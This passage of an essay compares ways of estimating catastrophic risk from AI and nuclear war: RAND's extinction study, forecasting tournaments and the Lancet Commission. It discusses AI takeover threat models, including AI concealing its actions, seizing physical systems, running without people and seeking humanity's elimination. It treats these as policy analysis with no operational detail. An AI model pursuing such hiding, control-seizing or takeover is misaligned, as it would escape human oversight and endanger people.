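Trees also cannot easily show feedback loops, such as the one between war, hunger and weak government, because a branch normally runs in one direction. Chin recommends traditional risk methods for simple chains of cause and effect, and other techniques for systems in which small failures interact. In one of these, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts study how people and machines control a system, and look for unsafe instructions and missing feedback as well as parts that might break. This can reveal dangers that a tree misses, but it does not produce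 a probability.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), three RAND researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try, and examined three possible methods.

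The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team could not rule out human extinction from engineered diseases. The researchers thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected. A few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so AI would also have to infect communities that had cut themselves off, or kill them in some other way.

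Someone could deliberately overheat the planet by releasing industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes could make the planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat", though the researchers were unsure how AI would contribute.

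RAND's finding on nuclear weapons does not rule out a nuclear war that involves AI, or one that kills most people. According to the Los Angeles Times, the team thought that safeguards in command systems prevent AI from causing nuclear use "at present", but that this could change if governments built AI into the decision to launch or if AI gained unauthorised access. Even Xia's worst famine estimate, more than 5 billion deaths, is consistent with RAND's conclusion because it leaves survivors.

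The study was designed to assess extinction, not collapse. Vermeer writes that "a simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough" to count. The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction, but a collapse would not necessarily require any of them.

| What AI would need for extinction | Would a collapse require it? |
|---|---|
| The goal of wiping out humanity | No. A false alarm or a human attacker could start the war. |
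| Control of key physical systems | No. People could launch the weapons themselves after bad advice. |
| The ability to persuade people or hide what it is doing | No. Governments could use AI openly. |
| The ability to keep running without people | No. A famine could continue after the computers stopped. |

This is a large part of why extinction is much harder to bring about than collapse. Vermeer says none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, whereas several routes to collapse could. The two outcomes are still connected. The Sociable reports that RAND, like ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, warned that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

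Critics say that RAND left out an important route. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a response from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, one participant argues that an AI system in control of a population could order some people to kill the rest, and would have as much time as it needed. This is a fair objection to RAND's list of three weapons, but it assumes that AI has already taken control of society, and how that would happen also needs explaining.

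Examining each method of attack separately can also understate the danger. RAND acknowledged that an attacker might combine them, for example by releasing a pathogen and firing nuclear weapons at the places where people survived. The combination might cause extinction even if the pathogen alone could not.

### Asking insurers to price a story

Scenario writers rarely have to say how likely the events they describe are or how much damage those events would do. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories about AI disasters and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Officials or company managers would then summarise the results, and the teams would repeat the process.

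American insurers already use scenarios to estimate losses from terrorism. In 2024, a government programme asked them to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, spreading radioactive caesium that the wind carries about ten kilometres north-east. The insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had ever happened, but they could make the estimate because they knew which buildings and firms they covered in the area.

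Carpenter and colleagues adapt a standard insurance formula for the total loss over a period *t*:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of disasters, which is random, and each *Z* is the cost of one of them. The average annual loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by their average cost. For example, a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance each year and a cost of $100 billion adds $1 billion to the average annual loss.

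Suppose somebody then thinks of a disaster missing from the list, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and a cost of $20 trillion. It adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss, so the original list had missed two-thirds of the total. This is why the researchers want people to keep inventing scenarios. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of yet, and they aim to shrink the last group. Looking only at past disasters would leave out the second and third groups.

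The researchers want to keep the two teams independent because someone who has spent weeks on a story may come to believe it. They also think the process could reduce excessive pessimism, since an underwriter might give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability. But the underwriters would still be guessing at the probability of something that has never happened, and the researchers accept that their method cannot remove this uncertainty.

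The Atlanta example is also hard to use in practice, because the chance of that exact bomb at that exact corner on that morning is almost zero. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the chance of any broadly similar attack, and they may disagree about what counts as similar. An AI scenario would have the same problem, and there would be no historical record comparable to the decades of bombings to guide the estimate.

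The method is probably better suited to a regional blackout than to the collapse of civilisation. Underwriters can add up the cost of spoiled stock and lost wages, but a money estimate means little for a disaster that destroys the currency and kills most of the people who would make claims. For collapse, it would make more sense to estimate deaths, lost harvests and years without electricity.

### Mapping failures without a probability

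Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki posted *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* on 8 October 2026. It describes possible paths from an AI failure to a permanent catastrophe and the safeguards that could stop each one, but gives no probability. For a failure to go that far, the harm has to have serious real-world effects, spread widely and overcome attempts to stop it, and people then have to fail to recover.

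The paper's subtitle calls this a "failure-mode analysis". In the standard version, engineers list the ways each part of a machine could fail and score each failure for how serious it would be, how often it is likely to happen and how easy it would be to notice. The Sienickis do not score failures. Some of their formulas contain quantities that nobody knows how to measure, such as the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it, which they describe as conceptual shorthand.

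Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision. It also makes the argument easier to check in one respect, because the Sienickis require separate evidence for every step.

A government cannot use a map like this to decide which danger to deal with first, because two paths may look equally serious on paper even if one is a thousand times as likely. If people gave rough probabilities with wide ranges, they would at least have to say where they disagree.

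Like RAND, the Sienickis are concerned with outcomes more severe than civilisational collapse, namely extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human control. If most of humanity starved and the survivors took 300 years to rebuild, that would be a collapse by Diamond's definition but might not count as any of these three.

### Vivid stories and missing branches

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a 1982 test of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although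 its story required an extra event.

The same could easily happen with AI. "A false alarm from an AI system leads to a nuclear war after a cyberattack on a satellite" may sound more convincing than "a nuclear war happens", because it includes a cause. Asking people to estimate the probability of the broader event first can help, since no specific scenario that includes the event can be more likely than the event itself.

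Leaving out safeguards makes a disaster look too likely. Suppose the 20 per cent chance of collapse in the example above ignored substitute foods and emergency rationing, which would prevent half of the collapses. Including them would cut the total from 0.15 to 0.075 per cent. But if the 20 per cent already allowed for them, halving it would count them twice. Anyone who builds a tree therefore has to state which safeguards each number includes.

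Leaving out routes makes the estimated total risk too low. Barrett and colleagues thought their model might have underestimated the overall risk of a mistaken nuclear war for this reason, even though some of their inputs were probably too high. Their tree includes only the United States and Russia, so it does not cover false alarms in India, Pakistan or China.

People are bad at noticing what a fault tree leaves out. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Some people saw a version with several major causes removed. They should have given a much higher probability to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they raised it far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

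Mechanics are familiar with cars that won't start and soon find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a researcher who leaves a route to collapse out of a fault tree may never discover the omission.

In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compared the methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use with limited resources, and value for communication and policy. They found that no method was best for every purpose. They were more critical of researchers in the field for often repeating numbers from poorly applied methods when better ones were available.

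By their standards, the 350-fold range from Barrett and colleagues is more useful than a single percentage, although it is harder to put in a headline. Quoting the 0.9 per cent median without the range makes the estimate look far more reliable than it is. Quoting the 0.15 per cent from the example above would be more misleading, because every number behind it is made up, but it could look just as authoritative in a table.

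## What surveys, forecasts and health models say about the odds

Several groups have estimated the risk of global catastrophe. Most of the estimates come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, or from forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to predict events accurately. A commission of health researchers has also estimated how many years of healthy life the world could lose.

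### Asking people for a probability

Estimates of the odds depend partly on who is asked. Specialists know their subject, but some chose it because they were already worried about it. Organisers therefore often include "superforecasters", generalists who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran those contests, found that superforecasters were sometimes more accurate than specialists.

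A forecasting question needs a clear event, a threshold and a deadline, because words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

The organisers also have to combine the answers. Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 30 per cent.

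| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 7.2% |
| Median (the middle answer) | 1% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the five and take the fifth root) | 0.7% |

The most worried person's answer accounts for most of the ordinary average. The median would stay at 1 per cent even if that answer rose to 90 per cent. The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the person who is almost sure nothing will happen.

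The method of averaging forecasts makes little difference when forecasters roughly agree. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put the chance of a very large war at between 20 and 40 per cent. The group published a geometric mean of 25 per cent, and an ordinary average gives nearly the same figure. But the group's forecasts of an alien invasion ranged from 0.00000025 to 0.1 per cent, a 400,000-fold difference, so the choice of method could greatly change the result.

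### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*, 88 superforecasters took part, along with about 80 specialists, including 32 on AI and 12 on nuclear weapons. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, then read another team's reasoning and updated their answers. Participants could win $1,000 for the most useful comments.

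The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. In the AI and nuclear rows, the specialists are people who work on that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
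| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* highlights the gap between superforecasters and experts, which is widest for AI. The superforecasters' figures imply that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with only about one in 50 nuclear catastrophes. These ratios are a rough guide, because dividing one median by another does not give an exact probability. The low nuclear figure is consistent with RAND's later failure to find a plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

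Discussion did little to close the gap. The institute then held a longer discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Both groups had heard each other's best arguments, so they evidently didn't disagree only because one side had missed an argument.

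### What a good track record can tell us

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers came within months or a few years, so they could find out when they had been too confident and adjust. Forecasters can't practise this way on nuclear wars.

Even decades without a nuclear war would barely help us choose between two forecasters whose estimates differ tenfold. Suppose one puts the annual chance of a nuclear war at 1 per cent and the other at 0.1 per cent. The chance of 20 years without a nuclear war is 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, if the first is right, and 0.999²⁰, or 98 per cent, if the second is. Twenty such years would therefore favour the second forecaster by only about 1.2 to 1.

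In 2005, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. None happened, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because a 20 per cent chance of an attack meant an 80 per cent chance of none.

Some short-term questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers, and they reflect poorly on the forecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups less on the speed of AI progress, especially the superforecasters. It is weaker evidence about their forecasts of catastrophe, because someone can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that people will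 keep it from killing hundreds of millions.

Forecasters also can't be paid for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. The organisers partly addressed this by rewarding participants who correctly predicted other people's forecasts. This encourages careful thought about the arguments, but participants who share a mistake can still score well.

### Nuclear catastrophe before 2045

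In a 2024 study, Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on the study's two questionnaires. The median estimate was 5 per cent among specialists, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent in a sample of the American public.

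A war that killed ten million people would be terrible, but it would kill only about 0.12 per cent of the world's population, far below the threshold in the 2022 tournament. Such a war could happen without any noticeable nuclear winter.

The 5 per cent risk by 2045 estimated in the 2024 survey of specialists is about 0.26 per cent a year if the risk is the same every year. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree gave a median of 0.9 per cent a year for a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia, or about 17 per cent over 20 years. Such a launch would very probably kill more than 10 million people, so the specialists either thought false alarms much less dangerous than the fault tree suggests or had never tried to add up the risk that way.

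The survey also covered events that might change the forecast. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median specialist put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. The median forecast stayed the same if missile submarines became easier to detect. That counts somewhat against the worry that AI tracking would make a first strike more tempting, though a minority may have expected a large effect without changing the median.

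Participants were more hopeful about communication. The median specialist thought a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 per cent, but gave it only a 15 per cent chance of being adopted. The next largest expected cut, 20 per cent, was from a review in each of those states of how to prevent accidental use of nuclear weapons. Both measures would help in a false alarm, whether or not AI caused it.

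### Slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey used the same kind of threshold as the tournament, the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years, but asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

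| Median expert forecast of an AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The participants broadly agreed that faster progress would leave less time to make laws and adapt. They disagreed about how bad a disaster would get. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

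These figures are lower than the 12 per cent that AI specialists gave in 2022, but they do not show a fall, because the 2022 figure covered every possible speed of progress and came from a different group of people.

In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. These much higher odds are for a far lower threshold of harm. The week-long American blackout that GovAI considered would only just meet it, and a single crash could too. Participants most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

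### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026, a 35-person commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* presented its findings on threats to health this century at the World Health Summit in Berlin. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, says the project took three years. The commission identified 17 major threats, including obesity, smoking, air pollution, climate change and war. It said only two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, had "extinction potential".

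The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine early deaths with illness:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with illness or disability × its severity

Severity runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The death of a child who would have lived another 80 years counts as 80 DALYs, and ten years with a condition rated 0.2 counts as two. The unit lets researchers compare a disease that kills a few people young with one that makes millions slightly ill.

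According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commission compared a plausible best scenario with a plausible worst one for each threat and added up the expected difference in harm from 2025 to 2100. Each total was meant to include only the harm that policy could prevent, rather than all the harm the threat is likely to do. For climate change, NDTV's *AI, Nuclear War, Bioweapons May Trigger End Of Humanity By 2100* reports that holding warming to around 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would avert 1.89 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The commission counted any threat above 1 billion DALYs as a major catastrophic threat.

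The figure for malicious AI was about 10.4 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), roughly the same as for obesity or natural pandemics, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Collaborators, 2025) put the worldwide total from illness and early death at 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023. If every year until 2100 were like 2023, malicious AI would account for about 5 per cent of the total.

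The similar totals for AI and obesity are based on very different evidence. Researchers have measured obesity in every country and tracked its effects on health. No malicious use of AI has yet caused harm on a global scale, so the commission had to rely on scenarios and forecasters. CNN reports that the forecasters showed "wide divergence" on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

An expected total also hides the probability behind it. In this invented example, everyone who dies would otherwise have had another 40 healthy years:

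- A 3.25 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people gives 0.0325 × 8 billion × 40 = 10.4 billion DALYs.
- Attacks that are certain to kill 260 million people give 260 million × 40 = 10.4 billion DALYs.

Governments would prepare quite differently for a small chance of extinction than for a disaster that is certain to happen but that most people would survive.

DALYs are an even poorer measure of collapse. If a million people abandoned a city and stayed healthy elsewhere, the DALY total would barely change. It would count the loss of a government, a power grid or the knowledge of how to make fertiliser only through the illness and death that followed. A total that stops at 2100 also leaves out the centuries that survivors might need to rebuild.

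#### What "extinction potential" means

The label describes how bad the worst outcome could be, not how likely it is, a distinction that headlines have tended to omit. *The Lancet*'s own editorial said the likelihood of both dangers "remains low", as quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

The commission described several pathways for AI, including biological weapons, autonomous nuclear weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. It also included losing control of AI systems that come to seek the "disempowerment or elimination" of humanity. The commission listed this under "malicious use", which is odd because it could happen without anybody meaning harm. These are arguments about what could happen. Ransomware alone seems very unlikely to cause extinction, so the case must rest mostly on engineered diseases and loss of control.

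The commission argued that a nuclear war would bring famine to every region. It called the risk "not hypothetical" and counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Those incidents are good evidence that a nuclear war could start by mistake, but they are not evidence about whether anyone would survive one.

The commission is more pessimistic on that point than Xia's famine study and RAND's extinction study, which both found that some people would survive even the worst nuclear war. But "extinction potential" here means only that the commission would not rule extinction out, and it did not show how extinction would happen.

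### A survey of perceptions and a government review

The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* for 2026 is based on the views of about 1,300 respondents on 28 risks. It measures how important or worrying people consider each risk. This can help a government see where it would find support for action, but a rise in the rankings does not mean that a risk has become more probable.

Perceptions of a danger can also change much faster than the danger itself. In polls cited by Williams and colleagues, the share of American adults who thought nuclear war was at least fairly likely within ten years rose from 34 per cent in February 2022 to 67 per cent in February 2024. These polls are not evidence that the risk doubled, though it may well have risen after Russia invaded Ukraine.

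A 2022 US law called for a government risk assessment with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, summarising what is known about six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

A list like this suits agencies that each deal with one hazard, but it is awkward for the chain from AI to famine, which involves at least two of the six. If an AI system's false warning started a nuclear war, the war could be classed under AI, nuclear war or both. The Lancet Commission's categories overlap in the same way, because it lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI and the use of nuclear weapons by AI among the causes of nuclear war. Adding its two totals could therefore count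 some deaths twice.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

| Source | Question | Time span | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Will AI kill over 10% of humanity within five years? | To 2100 | Forecasts with team discussion | Superforecasters 2.1%, AI specialists 12% |
| 2022 tournament | Will nuclear weapons kill at least 10%? | To 2100 | The same | Superforecasters 4%, nuclear specialists 8% |
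| Williams and colleagues | Will nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people? | To 2045 | Two surveys | Superforecasters 1%, specialists 5%, public 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Will AI kill over 10% within five years? | To 2100 | Survey with two scenarios | Experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Lancet Commission | How much healthy life could malicious AI cost? | 2025–2100 | Gap between best and worst scenarios | 10.4 billion DALYs |
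| UN *Global Risk Report* | How do people see 28 risks? | Views at the time | Survey of about 1,300 people | Perceptions, not probabilities |
| US assessment | What is known about six hazards? | Next 30 years, under the law | Review of evidence | A summary for each hazard |

Averaging the percentages would mix deadlines 55 years apart and death tolls that differ about 80-fold. An average of 5 per cent by 2045 and 8 per cent by 2100, for example, would not estimate the risk by either date.

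Converting the forecasts to annual rates allows for their different deadlines, but the results are still hard to reconcile. The superforecasters of 2024 gave a 1 per cent chance of 10 million nuclear deaths in about 20 years, or roughly 0.05 per cent a year. Those of 2022 gave about the same annual chance, 0.05 to 0.06 per cent, to a nuclear war that killed at least a tenth of humanity. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller disaster must be at least as likely, and most people would expect it to be much more likely.

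The comparison suggests that these probabilities are too rough for anyone to rely on a difference between 1 and 2 per cent. It doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the two groups were different and the first made its forecasts in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

None of the probabilities in the table is a probability of collapse. Mass death need not cause a collapse, as the Black Death shows, and a regional collapse like Mesopotamia's could fall far short of the tournament's threshold for catastrophe. Even a worldwide collapse might not meet the threshold if most of the deaths were spread over 20 or 30 years of poor harvests and failing hospitals. The probability of catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than the probability of collapse.

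### How much of the risk AI adds

The 2026 survey comes closest to isolating AI's contribution. The median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. But the slow-progress scenario still includes AI, such as the systems armies and hackers already use, so the difference reflects the added risk of faster progress rather than the risk of AI itself. Some of the extra danger could also come from other ways the scenarios might differ, such as a race between the United States and China that accompanies rapid progress.

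A question about "AI-related" catastrophe also leaves out the disasters that AI prevents, though preventing them lowers the chance of a catastrophe from any cause.

The experts put that chance at 15 per cent by 2100 if progress is rapid. The institute also calculated the share of each expert's total that came from AI. The median share was about 67 per cent with rapid progress and 30 per cent with slow progress. If the 2 per cent risk from AI under slow progress is 30 per cent of the total, the total is about 7 per cent, so rapid progress also adds roughly 8 points to the total. This is only a rough estimate, because it again divides one median by another, but it suggests the experts did not expect faster AI to make the other dangers much smaller.

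The shares also depend on which catastrophes people attribute to AI. Some experts thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one happening without it. Others treated nuclear war and pandemics as largely separate dangers. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of a nuclear war and still give very different figures for AI.

The risk figures leave out AI's possible benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts predicted that American life expectancy would rise by almost 16 years by 2100 with rapid progress and by six with slow progress. Only people who survived any earlier catastrophe would benefit from these gains.

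A better survey would define collapse by how much is lost and for how long, then ask forecasters for the chance of collapse from any cause, both in today's world and in the same world without advanced AI. They would probably find a world without advanced AI hard to picture, and their answers might differ as widely as they do now. But the difference between each person's two answers would at least be an estimate of how much AI adds to the risk.
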